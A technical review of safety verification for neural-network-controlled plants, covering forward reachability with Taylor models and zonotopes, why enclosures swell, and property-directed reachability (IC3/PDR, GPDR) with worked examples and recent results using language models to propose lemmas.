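# Property-directed reachability for systems controlled by neural networks

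## The control loop, the safety question and the cost of computing every reachable state

A neural-network-controlled system consists of a physical system, called the plant, and a neural network that reads the plant's state at regular intervals and sets its control input. The plant may be a car, an aircraft or a spacecraft approaching a dock. Engineers often train the network to imitate a slower controller that solves an optimisation problem at every reading. The trained network runs quickly and usually steers well, but engineers cannot tell directly from its weights what it will do in an untested state.

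Safety verification means proving that such a system never enters a state its designers have declared unsafe. Simulation cannot prove this, because the possible starting states form a continuum and any number of runs leaves most of them untested. The usual method therefore computes a set that encloses every state the system can reach, and checks that it contains no unsafe state. This can take far more computation than the proof needs, since the safety condition may be a single inequality. Property-directed methods use the safety condition to choose what to compute. The idea comes from model checking, the automated verification of circuits and programs, where it is called IC3 or PDR (property-directed reachability). Researchers have since applied parts of it to plants with neural controllers.

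### The closed loop

Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, describe the plant by a differential equation ẋ = f(x, u). Here x is the list of state variables (positions, speeds, angles) and u is the control input. At times 0, τ, 2τ and so on, the network N receives the current state, and its output serves as the control input until the next reading:

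ẋ(t) = f(x(t), uₖ), with uₖ = N(x(kτ)), for t between kτ and (k+1)τ.

Each period of length τ is a control step, during which the state changes while the input stays constant. The model treats the network's computation as instantaneous and allows simple fixed functions before and after the network, for instance to rescale its output. Other papers use a difference equation, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, N(xₖ)), which describes the state only at the readings. This is considerably easier to analyse, but it cannot show whether the plant becomes unsafe between two readings.

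The network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron is therefore either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off neurons the whole network is an affine function of the state. But the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

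One example is a cruise control benchmark from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, in which one car follows another (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The plant's six state variables are the position, speed and acceleration of each car. Every 0.1 seconds, a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the following car's acceleration. The lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead and suddenly brakes. For the next five seconds, the gap must be at least 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed.

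### Safe, unsafe and undecided

The safety question depends on the initial set X₀, which contains the states in which the system may start, and the unsafe set A. In the cruise example, A contains every state in which the gap is too small for the speed. The reachable set contains every state the system can enter from X₀, either within a time limit or at any time. The safety property requires that the reachable set and A have no state in common.

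Computing the exact reachable set is undecidable for nonlinear plants in general, so tools compute an over-approximation, which is a simpler set that contains the true one. If the over-approximation does not intersect A, neither does the true set, and the system is safe. If it does intersect A, the result is inconclusive, because the system may never visit the states in the overlap. A verdict of "unsafe" requires an actual run that reaches A. Tools in the competition search for such a run by simulation, and some then enclose it rigorously, since ordinary simulation is approximate. If a tool finds neither an over-approximation that avoids A nor a run that reaches it, the verdict is "unknown". This verdict reflects the precision of the analysis and is not evidence against the controller.

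An enclosure of the first K control steps proves safety only for a time Kτ. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal languages in which engineers write safety requirements, and these languages distinguish "always" from "always between times a and b". A five-second guarantee may be enough for a braking manoeuvre, but it isn't enough for a controller that balances a pole or holds an aircraft level.

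Proving that a system is safe for all time usually requires an inductive invariant, a set that contains the initial states and that no step leaves. A system that starts in such a set stays there, so it is always safe if the set contains no unsafe state. The invariant can be much larger than the reachable set, so it need not follow the system's motion closely, but it is hard to find. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) observe in *POLAR-Express* that invariants remain difficult to compute for plants with many variables and general nonlinear dynamics. They give this as the reason most existing methods cover only a bounded time, propagating sets of states forward step by step.

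### One cycle of the forward method

The algorithm of Schilling and colleagues, a good example of the forward method, represents sets in two ways. A Taylor model is a polynomial over a box of parameters plus a small error interval, so it can follow a curved set closely. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each scaled by its own coefficient between −1 and 1, which makes it a symmetric polytope. The algorithm uses Taylor models for the plant, whose nonlinear equation bends sets, and zonotopes for the network, because the matrix multiplication in each layer turns a zonotope into another zonotope exactly and only the activation functions need approximation.

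Suppose the algorithm has a Taylor model that encloses all states possible at time kτ. One cycle then runs as follows.

1. Convert the Taylor model to a zonotope.
2. Pass the zonotope through the network layer by layer. The outcome is a zonotope that contains every control input the network could choose.
3. Convert that zonotope to a Taylor model and attach it to the Taylor model of the states, as extra variables that do not change during the step.
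4. Advance the plant by one control step. This gives an enclosure of all states the system passes through between kτ and (k+1)τ, and its value at the final instant is the starting set for the next cycle.

After K cycles, the union of the K enclosures contains every state the system can reach up to time Kτ, and the tool compares this union with the unsafe set.

Step 1 already loses some precision, because a zonotope cannot represent nonlinear terms. In an example from the paper, the first coordinate of a Taylor model is 0.6a² − 0.5a + 0.4b + 1.7, with a and b between −1 and 1. The term 0.6a² lies between 0 and 0.6, so the conversion replaces it with 0.3 ± 0.3, which gives 2.0 − 0.5a + 0.4b ± 0.3. The zonotope contains every original point, but it also contains points outside the original set, because the new interval does not depend on a as the squared term did. To limit this error, step 3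 converts only the control inputs back to a Taylor model. The states keep their old Taylor model, with all the relations among them that it records.

Their main test used a simple vehicle model with four state variables, a network of 500 neurons and 50 control steps. The task was to prove that the vehicle arrives in a small target region after ten seconds, which requires the same enclosures as a safety proof. When they analysed the whole initial set at once, the final enclosure extended beyond the target in one variable. They then divided the initial set into 24 boxes, analysed each box separately and completed the proof in 93 seconds on a laptop. Splitting works because approximation errors are smaller for smaller sets.

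JuliaReach, a tool from the same researchers, still used this algorithm in the 2026 competition and needed about seven seconds for the vehicle. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a closely related scheme that keeps the Taylor models for the plant but bounds the network with CROWN, which replaces each neuron with linear upper and lower bounds.

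### Why the enclosure swells

The bounds computed in each cycle add some states that the system cannot reach, and the next cycle's calculation starts from those states too. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, identifies feedback as the fundamental difference from analysing a network in isolation. The network's outputs influence its next inputs, so any slack in the bounds compounds.

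The simplest source of growth in the computed set, called the wrapping effect, occurs even without a neural network. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) revisits a classical example by Ramon Moore, in which the plant rotates a small square of states around the origin. The true set never changes size. An algorithm that stores only boxes with sides parallel to the axes must draw a new box around the tilted square after a rotation by an angle θ, which multiplies the width by |cos θ| + |sin θ|. At 45 degrees the factor is about 1.41. After eight such rotations, the true square is back where it began, but the box is 16 times as wide.

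Losing the connection between the state and the control input does more harm, because a controller works by choosing the input to suit the state. For example, consider a plant with one variable that moves from x to x + u in each step, and a network of two ReLU neurons that outputs u = −x/2. The true next state is x/2, so states between −1 and 1 move to between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that keeps only the output range records that u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, but not which u belongs to which x. When it adds the ranges of x and u, it finds that the next state lies between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the true states are within 0.001 of zero, but the computed bounds are about ±58, so a stable system appears unstable. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) notes that using the full output range in this way treats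 the network as an adversary that can choose the worst input for every state.

*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) gives an example of how fast the uncertainty can grow. In a linear filter, each new value equals 1.8 times the last one, minus 0.9 times the one before, plus a nearly constant input. The true values settle near 14. But when interval arithmetic subtracts one interval from another, it adds their widths, so the uncertainty follows the same formula with a plus in place of the minus. It starts at 0.1, passes 100 at step 10 and 300,000 at step 20, and reaches about 10³³ at step 100.

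A neural network adds another feedback, because a wider set of states gives looser bounds on the network's output, which in turn widen the next set. When a neuron's input is certain to be positive or certain to be negative, the ReLU function is linear over that range and the tool loses no precision. When the input may have either sign, the tool has to bound the function between two straight lines. At zero, where the function bends, the gap between these lines is 0.05 for inputs between −0.1 and 0.1, and 0.5 for inputs between −1 and 1.

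Several methods slow the growth, but all of them take more computing time. Wang and colleagues carry the state through the loop as a function of the initial state, so that terms like x and −x/2 can still cancel. This requires arithmetic with large polynomials in many variables. (They class JuliaReach as a tool that encloses only ranges, but it does preserve relations among the state variables.) Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, enclose several control steps in one optimisation problem, which avoids drawing a new box after each step but makes the problem larger. Splitting also helps, but the number of pieces multiplies with every variable that the tool has to divide.

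None of this has eliminated the problem. In the 2026 competition, one benchmark was a spacecraft that docks under a speed limit, with a reading every second for 40 seconds. The simulated runs look stable, but the reachable set computed by CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, "explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove the property only after halving the range of initial velocities. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to the speed limit, which is a nonlinear condition. But an enclosure that grows this much would also be too large to prove most linear conditions. For another hard case, a pole balanced on a cart with 50 readings per second, they suspect that the high frequency of the control steps is the cause.

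### What one property leaves unused

This computation describes the complete state at every step, whatever property is being checked. The cruise property depends only on whether the gap minus 1.4 times the following car's speed falls below 10. Another benchmark, a quadrotor, has twelve state variables, but its requirement concerns only the altitude. A forward method still encloses all twelve variables over 50 control steps.

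The other eleven variables still matter. The quadrotor's altitude changes at a rate that depends on three velocities and two angles, which depend on further variables in turn, so a method cannot simply delete variables from the system. It can, however, avoid computing more than the safety question requires in three respects: the directions in which the enclosure is tight, the regions of the state space it covers, and the precision with which it covers them. A method may reduce the work in one of these respects without reducing it in the other two.

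To check the cruise property at a given instant, a tool needs only the minimum of one linear expression over the reachable states, which is a bound on the set in one direction. If it has a box instead, with a lower and an upper limit for each of the six variables, it has to combine the rearmost position of the lead car with the foremost position and highest speed of the following car. There may be no reachable state with all three values, and in that case the box's twelve limits give a worse answer than the single number computed for the right direction. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how a current verifier computes such a number. It starts from the coefficients of the expression and works backward through the plant and the network, keeping linear bounds on that expression throughout. However, a step-by-step method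 has to start the next control step from a set of states, and a bound in one direction does not describe a set well enough for that.

A region is irrelevant when no state in it can lead to a violation. Akinwande and colleagues state the safety property in two ways. The forward version says that the sets of states reachable from X₀ avoid A at every step. The backward version says that X₀ contains none of the states from which the system may enter A within the time limit. When disturbances act on the plant, a state has several possible successors, and one unsafe successor makes it dangerous even if the others are safe. The analysis can skip states outside the dangerous region, such as those in which a following car is far behind the lead car and slower than it. But computing the dangerous region requires working backward through the network, from outputs to inputs, which is harder than running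 it forward.

Precision matters only near the boundary between safe and unsafe states. At the start of the cruise scenario, the gap exceeds the required distance by at least 26 metres, so a five-metre error in the enclosure would not affect the proof there, but it would make the proof fail at an instant when the true margin is two metres. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe therefore computes a rough bound for a whole box of states, discards the box if the bound proves the property, and splits only the boxes that remain undecided. Schilling and colleagues instead produced the 24 boxes in the vehicle example by cutting the initial set into a uniform grid, regardless of which parts were in doubt.

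## How property-directed search proves safety in model checking

One algorithm from hardware verification saves work on directions, regions and precision in a safety proof. It builds an inductive invariant from small facts, adding each one only to rule out a state that would lead to a violation. *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (Bradley, 2011) introduced the algorithm with a program called IC3 (Incremental Construction of Inductive Clauses for Indubitable Correctness). IC3 had taken third place in the 2010 hardware model checking competition, just behind two mature systems that each combined several methods.

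Een, Mishchenko and Brayton then simplified the algorithm in *Efficient Implementation of Property Directed Reachability*. They named it PDR, since Bradley had named only his program. With ten minutes for each of 274 hard industrial problems, their version solved 38 and Bradley's solved 21.

Property-directed reachability was originally a method for checking digital circuits. A circuit's state is a list of bits, so the circuit has finitely many states. A logical formula describes which states can follow which. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula over true-or-false variables has a solution, can use this formula to answer questions about a single step from one state to the next. An SMT solver does the same for formulas with arithmetic.

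### Lemmas instead of one large invariant

The obvious candidate for an inductive invariant is the safety property itself. Proving it by induction requires checking that every initial state satisfies the property and that every step from a state that satisfies it leads to another that does. The second check usually fails even when the system is safe, because the property also holds in states that the system never reaches, and a step from one of these can violate it.

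Bradley's *Understanding IC3* gives the example of a program that starts with x = y = 1 and repeatedly replaces x with x + 1 and y with y + x. The property y ≥ 1 always holds, but the state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies it and steps to y = 0. The program never reaches that state because x ≥ 0 always holds. This lemma can be proved on its own, since it is true at the start and every step preserves it. Given the lemma, y ≥ 1 can be proved too, because every step from a state with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1 leads to a state with y ≥ 1. This makes y ≥ 1 inductive relative to x ≥ 0.

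Before IC3, Bradley and Zohar Manna had built a model checker on this pattern. It took a state that could lead to a violation and searched for a lemma that excluded the state and was inductive relative to the lemmas it already had. Some unreachable states have no such lemma, at least not in the simple form the program could express, and it had to remove those states individually. IC3 requires its lemmas to hold only for some number of steps from the start. Bradley shows that in a safe finite system, every state that leads to a violation has a lemma that meets this weaker requirement.

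### Frames, obligations and the two ways of stopping

The algorithm keeps a sequence of frames F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. Frame Fᵢ is an over-approximation of the states reachable in at most i steps, and the program stores it as a list of lemmas. In Bradley's version the frames satisfy four conditions whenever a new round begins:

- F₀ is the initial set X₀.
- Each frame contains the frame before it.
- No frame contains an unsafe state.
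- Every step from a state in Fᵢ, for i below k, leads to a state in Fᵢ₊₁.

A state in Fᵢ is therefore at least k − i + 1 steps from a violation, since the next k − i steps stay inside safe frames. The algorithm first checks that no violation occurs at the start or after one step. It then sets k = 1, lets F₁ be the set of all safe states, and repeats the following round.

1. The solver looks for a state in Fₖ from which one step leads to an unsafe state. If there is none, the algorithm goes to step 5.
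2. If the solver returns such a state s, the algorithm records a proof obligation: s must be unreachable within k steps.
3. To discharge an obligation for s at frame i, the solver checks whether any step leads into s from a state that lies in Fᵢ₋₁ and differs from s. If there is no such step, and s is not an initial state, then s is unreachable within i steps. The algorithm generalises the exclusion to as many other states as it can and adds the resulting lemma to F₁, …, Fᵢ.
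4. If there is such a step, the solver returns its starting state t. Since t leads to s and s leads to a violation, t becomes an obligation at frame i − 1. The algorithm deals with t and then returns to s.
5. Once no state in Fₖ has an unsafe successor, the algorithm opens a new frame Fₖ₊₁, which again starts as the set of all safe states. It then pushes lemmas forward. If a lemma of Fᵢ still holds after any single step from Fᵢ, the algorithm adds it to Fᵢ₊₁.

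The search can stop with a proof or a counterexample. If pushing makes two neighbouring frames Fᵢ and Fᵢ₊₁ equal, every step from Fᵢ leads back into Fᵢ. Since Fᵢ also contains the initial states and no unsafe state, it is an inductive invariant that proves safety. If the chain of obligations reaches an initial state, following the chain forward from there gives a run that ends in a violation.

Step 3 uses induction by requiring the starting state to differ from s. Without this condition, the check would fail whenever s can step to itself, even if no other state leads to s. The check remains sound with the condition because a run starts outside s and all earlier frames lie inside Fᵢ₋₁, so none of the first i steps can enter s from outside. When Een and colleagues left the condition out, their program solved 704 of the 2010 competition problems instead of 723.

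Generalisation uses the same check on larger sets. A circuit state is described by a long conjunction of literals, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 2 is off and …". Dropping one literal doubles the number of states that fit the description. The algorithm drops a literal and repeats the check. If the larger set is still unreachable within i steps, the literal stays out; otherwise, the algorithm restores it. The solver also reports which literals it used to rule out a step, so the algorithm can often discard many of the others at once. Somenzi and Bradley note in *IC3* that removing one bad state at a time would be impractical for all but the simplest systems.

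The algorithm always takes the obligation with the lowest frame index first. This order ensures that the algorithm terminates and also guides the search for bugs, because the index is an estimate of how close the state is to the initial states. In one of Bradley's test runs, the program found a counterexample of length 92 when k had reached only 57.

The search must end for a finite system because every new lemma removes at least one state from a frame. The theoretical limit on the number of frames is about 2ⁿ for a circuit with n bits. Een and colleagues point out that this bound does not explain why the algorithm works well in practice.

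### A system with three variables

A small control loop shows how the steps fit together. The plant has state variables x, y and z. In every control step it adds the control input to x, halves y and adds 1 to z. The network reads x and y and outputs −x/2 + 0.1·ReLU(y). Plant and network together therefore give

x′ = x/2 + 0.1·ReLU(y),  y′ = y/2,  z′ = z + 1.

Initially x lies in [−1, 1], and y and z lie in [0, 1]. A state is unsafe if x ≥ 2. The variables are real numbers, so an SMT solver answers the queries.

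No initial state is unsafe, and after one step x is at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The algorithm therefore starts with F₀ as the initial set and F₁ as the candidate invariant "x below 2". The solver looks for a state in F₁ with an unsafe successor and finds, for instance, x = 1.9, y = 20, z = 7. The next value of x is 0.95 + 2 = 2.95, so the candidate is not inductive.

This state becomes an obligation at frame 1. A state with y = 20 can only come from a state with y = 40, and no initial state has y = 40, so the obligation holds. The algorithm can then generalise to all states with y = 20 by dropping z = 7 and x = 1.9, because the argument about y does not depend on them. Because the variables are numbers rather than bits, it can also relax an equation to an inequality, and here it widens the excluded set from y = 20 to y > 10. The new lemma is y ≤ 10. It holds initially, where y is at most 1,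 and a step from y ≤ 10 leads to y ≤ 5.

F₁ now contains the states with x below 2 and y ≤ 10. From any of them, x/2 is below 1 and 0.1·ReLU(y) is at most 1, so the next x is below 2 and the solver finds no further bad state. The algorithm opens F₂, again with "x below 2", and pushes y ≤ 10 into it. The two frames are now equal, so "x below 2 and y ≤ 10" is an inductive invariant, which completes the proof after one lemma.

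The invariant is very loose. In real runs neither x nor y ever exceeds 1, but the invariant allows x up to 2 and y up to 10, and it sets no lower bound on y. Any upper bound on y from 1 to 10 would have worked. A smaller bound would exclude initial states, and a larger one would allow a state that steps to x ≥ 2.

The variable z grows forever, and the proof does not mention it. In fact no inductive invariant for this system can include an upper bound on z, since z eventually passes every bound. The algorithm could still try one along the way. The value z = 7 is also impossible after one step, so the lemma z < 7 would exclude the bad state from F₁ just as well. But z = 6.5 steps to 7.5, so the algorithm could not push this lemma into F₂. The same values of x and y would turn up again there, and sooner or later a lemma about y would have to deal with them. (If the network also read z, leaving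 it out would not be so easy.)

Without generalisation the search would never end. Excluding only the state x = 1.9, y = 20 leaves x = 1.9, y = 19 and infinitely many others. Working backward from the bad state also goes on forever, since its predecessor has x = −4.2 and y = 40, the one before that has x = −24.4 and y = 80, and so on. The lemma y ≤ 10 excludes this whole chain. Bradley's proof that the algorithm terminates covers only finite systems, and with real-valued variables termination depends on finding lemmas like this one. A generalised form of PDR, GPDR, handles such variables. *Generalized Property-Directed Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (Suenaga and Ishizawa, 2019) extends GPDR to systems that also evolve in continuous time.

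### Comparison with exact sets and with unrolling

Older model checkers compute exact sets of states, which Somenzi and Bradley describe as the two extremes among the invariants that prove a property. Working forward from the initial states gives the smallest invariant, the set of reachable states. Working backward from the unsafe states gives the largest, the set of all states that can never lead to a violation. Any invariant between these two also proves the property, and it may be much simpler than either.

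The three-variable system shows how large the difference can be. Its exact reachable set has to track z as it grows without bound. The other extreme is the set of all states that never become unsafe. From a state with y ≥ 0, the value of x after n steps is (x + 0.2·n·y)/2ⁿ, so the state is in this set only if x + 0.2·n·y < 2ⁿ⁺¹ for every n. None of these infinitely many inequalities is redundant. For example, the state x = −10, y = 50 is safe now and after one step, but reaches x = 2.5 after two. The invariant that PDR finds lies between the extremes and consists of two inequalities. Somenzi and Bradley observe that proofs are often quick because the frames stay loose.

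Another family of methods unrolls the system. Bounded model checking joins k copies of the step formula end to end and uses a solver to search for a run from an initial state to an unsafe one. This is usually the quickest way to find a bug that takes only a few steps to reach, but the formula grows with every step. Like a forward enclosure, the search covers only a bounded number of steps.

k-induction tries to close this gap by proving that a violation cannot follow k consecutive safe states, increasing k if the proof fails. For a finite system some k suffices, although it may be impractically large. In the three-variable system no k suffices, because for every k there is an unreachable state from which the first violation comes after exactly k steps, so k-induction would need the lemma about y from another source.

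Interpolation, which Kenneth McMillan introduced in 2003, was the strongest complete method before IC3. It also unrolls the system, and it uses the solver's proof that the unrolled formula has no solution to over-approximate the next reachable states. If the approximation is too coarse, the method typically starts again with a longer unrolling, whereas PDR keeps its frames and repairs them with new lemmas. In the tests by Een and colleagues, PDR solved 723 of the 2010 competition problems and interpolation solved 656. Most of the difference was in proofs of safety, where PDR completed 420 and interpolation 362. The two methods found nearly the same number of counterexamples. Interpolation solved only 11 of the hard industrial problems, but these included a few that neither version of PDR solved.

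PDR uses short formulas but needs many queries. On one competition problem, Bradley's program made 753,335 queries in 178 seconds and finished with an invariant of 1,723 lemmas. Each query concerned a single step and took a fraction of a millisecond.

### What directs the search, and what slows it down

The search is property-directed because it generates every lemma to rule out a particular state that leads to a violation. Bradley contrasts this with an earlier method of generating linear inequalities, which enumerated all the invariants of a given form. That method produced the tightest description of the reachable states that the form allowed, which could be far tighter than proving the property required.

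In the three-variable system, the safety limit on x determines how precisely the algorithm must describe y. If only states with x ≥ 5 were unsafe, the lemma y ≤ 25 would be enough. If states with x ≥ 1.1 were unsafe, the bound on y would have to be lowered to 5.5. If the property were instead that y stays below 3, induction would succeed immediately, and the proof would involve neither x nor z.

This efficiency depends on good generalisation, which also takes most of the time. Een and colleagues found that about 80% of the running time went to blocking states, mostly to removing literals. Bradley tried a faster variant that put less effort into generalisation, but it produced weaker lemmas and solved 31 fewer competition problems.

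If a lemma excludes too few states, the solver keeps returning similar ones. If it excludes too many, it may hold for the first few steps and then fail, so the algorithm cannot push it forward. Somenzi and Bradley give an example with four states. The system stays in its initial state forever, and the other three states form a chain that ends in an unsafe state. The algorithm has to exclude the middle state of the chain. One lemma excludes it together with its predecessor, which completes the proof. Another excludes it together with its successor. This leaves the predecessor in the frame, so the lemma does not carry over to the next frame and the algorithm needs at least one more round. Both lemmas are correct and equally short, so their form does not show which is better.

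Running time also depends partly on luck. Bradley reports that replacing the solver, or making a seemingly harmless change to it, can greatly alter the running time even if the average query takes as long as before. A solver that is too deterministic may return a series of similar states, which keeps the algorithm searching one small region of the state space.

Another limit is that each lemma in the original algorithm is a clause, a statement such as "bit 3 is off or bit 7 is on". Een and colleagues see this restriction as a possible drawback, but also as the reason generalisation is efficient, since it only has to drop literals.

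### Better generalisation in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has concentrated on generalisation. Its test systems are digital circuits, including processors, and communication protocols, not plants with neural controllers.

When the standard method fails to drop a literal, the solver has found a state that can reach the enlarged set in one step. An older refinement, CTG (for "counterexample to generalisation"), tries to block that state too, and if it succeeds, the literal can be dropped. In *Extended CTG Generalization and Dynamic Adjustment of Generalization Strategies in IC3*, Su, Ci and colleagues (2025) also tried to block the state's predecessors, and their predecessors in turn. The extra queries are unnecessary for states that are easy to block, so their DynAMic method counts the failed attempts to block a state and switches to a stronger strategy only as the count rises.

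*A-IC3* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) replaces this fixed rule with one that learns during the proof. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks one of several options and learns from the results which work best. Before each generalisation, the program uses features such as the number of waiting obligations and the number of lemmas in the frame to pick one of seven strategies. It scores the result by how short the lemma is and how far it can be pushed. Both groups used the model checker rIC3 and allowed an hour for each problem.

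| Generalisation strategy | Solved of 536 circuits, Su and colleagues | Solved of 914 circuits, Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 398 | 603 |
| CTG | 407 | 629 |
| Extended CTG | 415 | not tested |
| DynAMic | 432 | 627 |
| Learned choice | not tested | 653 |

The gains are moderate. The learned choice solved about 4% more problems than CTG and left 261 of the 914 unsolved. DynAMic solved 25 more problems than CTG in the earlier test but two fewer in the later one. The two tests used different problem sets and settings, so their results are not directly comparable, but the change suggests that thresholds set by hand do not transfer well. Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of 50 problems over the standard strategy, 35 of which are additional proofs of safety.

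Choosing better clauses does not help when the invariant has no short description in clauses. *CIII* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit that adds the same three numbers in two different orders and must produce equal results. The proof needs the lemma r₁ + r₂ = r₃ + r₄, where the r's are intermediate values. Because of the carries, the number of clauses needed to express this equation over individual bits grows exponentially with the width of the numbers. An engineer or a language model can identify the equation immediately from the design.

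One tool gives a language model the source code of the circuit and a state or short run that shows why induction fails, and the model proposes helper lemmas. A bounded search for violations filters out wrong proposals. IC3 and k-induction then try to prove the remaining lemmas, and if they fail, the model receives the new failed proof attempt and tries again. The test consisted of 222 checks that three small RISC-V processors follow their specification. Conventional tools left 76 of these unproved after five hours each. With lemmas from ChatGPT-5.2, the tool proved 43 of the 76, one of them only after the time limit.

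That result covers every hard check on two of the processors and none of the 33 on the third, serv. Serv handles data one bit at a time, so an instruction can take dozens of cycles, and a wrong lemma may fail only after nearly 100 cycles, too late for the bounded search to detect. The tool also failed on real 32-bit multiplication, and the successful proofs used a simplified substitute for multiplication and division. The comparison somewhat favours the language model, because it had the source code, while the conventional tools had only the compiled circuit.

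Other projects use learning at different points of the algorithm. *LeGend* (2026) generates lemmas for hardware from data. *IC3-Evolve* (2026) uses a language model to improve the program's heuristics in advance, and checks the resulting proofs and counterexamples. In *Agentic-IC3* (2026), a language model steers the search itself, which works with whole numbers instead of single bits, so the lemmas can contain equations and comparisons. Language models still make elementary mistakes in this work. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025) reports that on larger versions of one circuit, the main obstacle for some models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was writing loops the language did not allow.

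The clearest evidence on what PDR adds to a language model comes from distributed protocols, the rules several computers follow to agree on a decision. *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) puts a model inside the PDR loop. The loop finds bad states and traces them backward, and the model proposes lemmas to exclude them. A solver checks every proposal before it enters a frame, so a wrong lemma wastes time but cannot make the proof unsound.

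One example is two-phase commit, in which a group of computers either all carry out a transaction or all abandon it. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the complete invariant, it made 44 attempts and ran out of time. Many of its lemmas were correct, but each attempt contained some that were too strong, and the failed check did not show which. Inside the loop, two calls to the same model were enough, and the proof took 171 seconds. The older tool IC3PO, which exploits the symmetry between the computers, took two seconds.

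The combination solved all 29 protocols in the test, while IC3PO solved 26 and Claude Opus 4.6 alone solved 23. When Cao and colleagues used the weaker Gemini 3 Flash in the loop instead, the combination solved 27. On these protocols, giving the model one bad state or a small batch at a time mattered more than using the stronger model.

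## Property-directed search when the system evolves in continuous time

As the three-variable system showed, excluding bad states one at a time never ends when the variables are real numbers. A plant's state also changes continuously rather than in discrete steps. Researchers adapted PDR first to real-valued states that change in discrete steps, and then to systems governed by differential equations. None of the systems they tested contains a neural network, so the difficulties they met come from the plant alone.

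### Lemmas for real-valued states

Hoder and Bjørner (2012), in *Generalized Property Directed Reachability*, separated the search from the system under analysis. In their version, GPDR, everything specific to the system sits in a forward predicate transformer. This operation takes a set of states S and returns the initial states together with every state that one step from S can reach:

T(S) = X₀ ∪ {x′ : some x in S can step to x′}.

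The search rules depend on the system only through T. Each frame Fᵢ₊₁ must contain T(Fᵢ), and the algorithm may exclude a state s from Fᵢ₊₁ if s lies outside T(Fᵢ). The same search therefore works for any system if we can write down T and answer questions about it.

GPDR accepts as a lemma any clause that holds throughout T(Fᵢ) and fails in s. Such a clause is an interpolant, a formula that follows from one description and contradicts another. The possible lemmas range from the weakest, which excludes only the point s, to the strongest, which is T(Fᵢ) itself. The strongest lemma does not depend on s, and writing it as a formula over the new state requires quantifier elimination, a computationally demanding procedure that removes the "for some x" from a formula.

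GPDR finds a lemma between these extremes in the solver's proof. By Farkas' lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, one can multiply each by some non-negative number and add the results to get a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. The SMT solver finds these multipliers as a by-product of its search. Using them to add only the inequalities from T(Fᵢ) gives an inequality that holds there and excludes s.

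In the three-variable system, the algorithm had to exclude the state x = 1.9, y = 20, z = 7 from F₁. The initial value satisfies y₀ ≤ 1, and the step halves it, so 2y − y₀ ≤ 0. Adding these inequalities gives 2y ≤ 1, which contradicts y = 20. The initial states allow y up to 1, so the lemma that covers both cases is y ≤ 1. Together with x < 2, it forms an inductive invariant, as did the looser bound y ≤ 10. A proof that used z instead would again give a lemma that soon fails. Hoder and Bjørner propose adding several lemmas at once, each from a different proof of the same exclusion.

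They also sketch a proof that this search always terminates for timed systems. The only continuous variables in these systems are clocks, which all advance at the same rate and may reset to zero at a jump. Conditions compare a clock, or the difference between two clocks, with a constant. Every lemma then uses comparisons from a finite set, so the search eventually runs out of new lemmas.

Other systems have no such guarantee. Hoder and Bjørner give the example of a program that starts with x = y = 0 and repeatedly adds 1 to x and 2 to y. The property y = 2x is inductive, but GPDR starts each new frame as the set of all states, not all safe states, so it has to build this equation from lemmas about individual bad states. The multipliers do not produce it. Their remedy is to carry more information backward. When the search steps back from the bad state x = 3, y = 4 to x = 2, y = 2, it also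 records the condition y ≠ 2x, which made the later state bad. The algorithm can then exclude every state that satisfies this condition. Their measured comparison used 2,906 programs with only true-or-false variables. For arithmetic, they report successes on timed systems and device drivers but give no figures.

### Searching over predicates

Numeric variables also make it harder to find predecessors. For a circuit, the solver returns the bits before and after a step, and the algorithm keeps the bits from before. With numeric variables, the algorithm needs a whole set of predecessors, and the old values are harder to separate from the new ones in the step formula. One earlier adaptation used quantifier elimination here too.

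*IC3 Modulo Theories via Implicit Predicate Abstraction* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2013) keeps a finite list of predicates, such as x < 2 and y ≤ 1, which divides the state space into cells. Two states belong to the same cell if the same predicates hold in both. Frames, obligations and lemmas contain only predicates from the list. When the solver finds a state that leads to a violation, the program records which predicates hold there and makes the whole cell the next obligation. It never computes in advance which cells lead to which, since the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of predicates.

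A chain of cells may lead to a violation even though no single run passes through all of them. The program therefore checks each chain against the exact system. If no run follows the chain, interpolation supplies new predicates that rule it out. New predicates only split existing cells, so earlier lemmas remain valid. Cimatti and colleagues prove that the search terminates once the list contains enough predicates for a proof, but they cannot guarantee that refinement will find those predicates.

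The three-variable system needs no refinement. The list starts with the inequalities that define the initial set and the safety property, and two of these, y ≤ 1 and x < 2, already form an invariant.

On problems in linear real arithmetic, the predicate version solved every problem that the group's earlier program solved, plus 20 more. A version that explicitly computed the abstract system solved only 10 problems in total. Explicit methods usually fail with a few dozen predicates, while the predicate version used up to 800. In a preliminary test on timed automata, the predicate version solved 100 problems in 772 seconds. Z3's implementation of GPDR also solved 100, in 1,535 seconds, and ATMOC, a specialised tool, solved 41 in 3,953 seconds.

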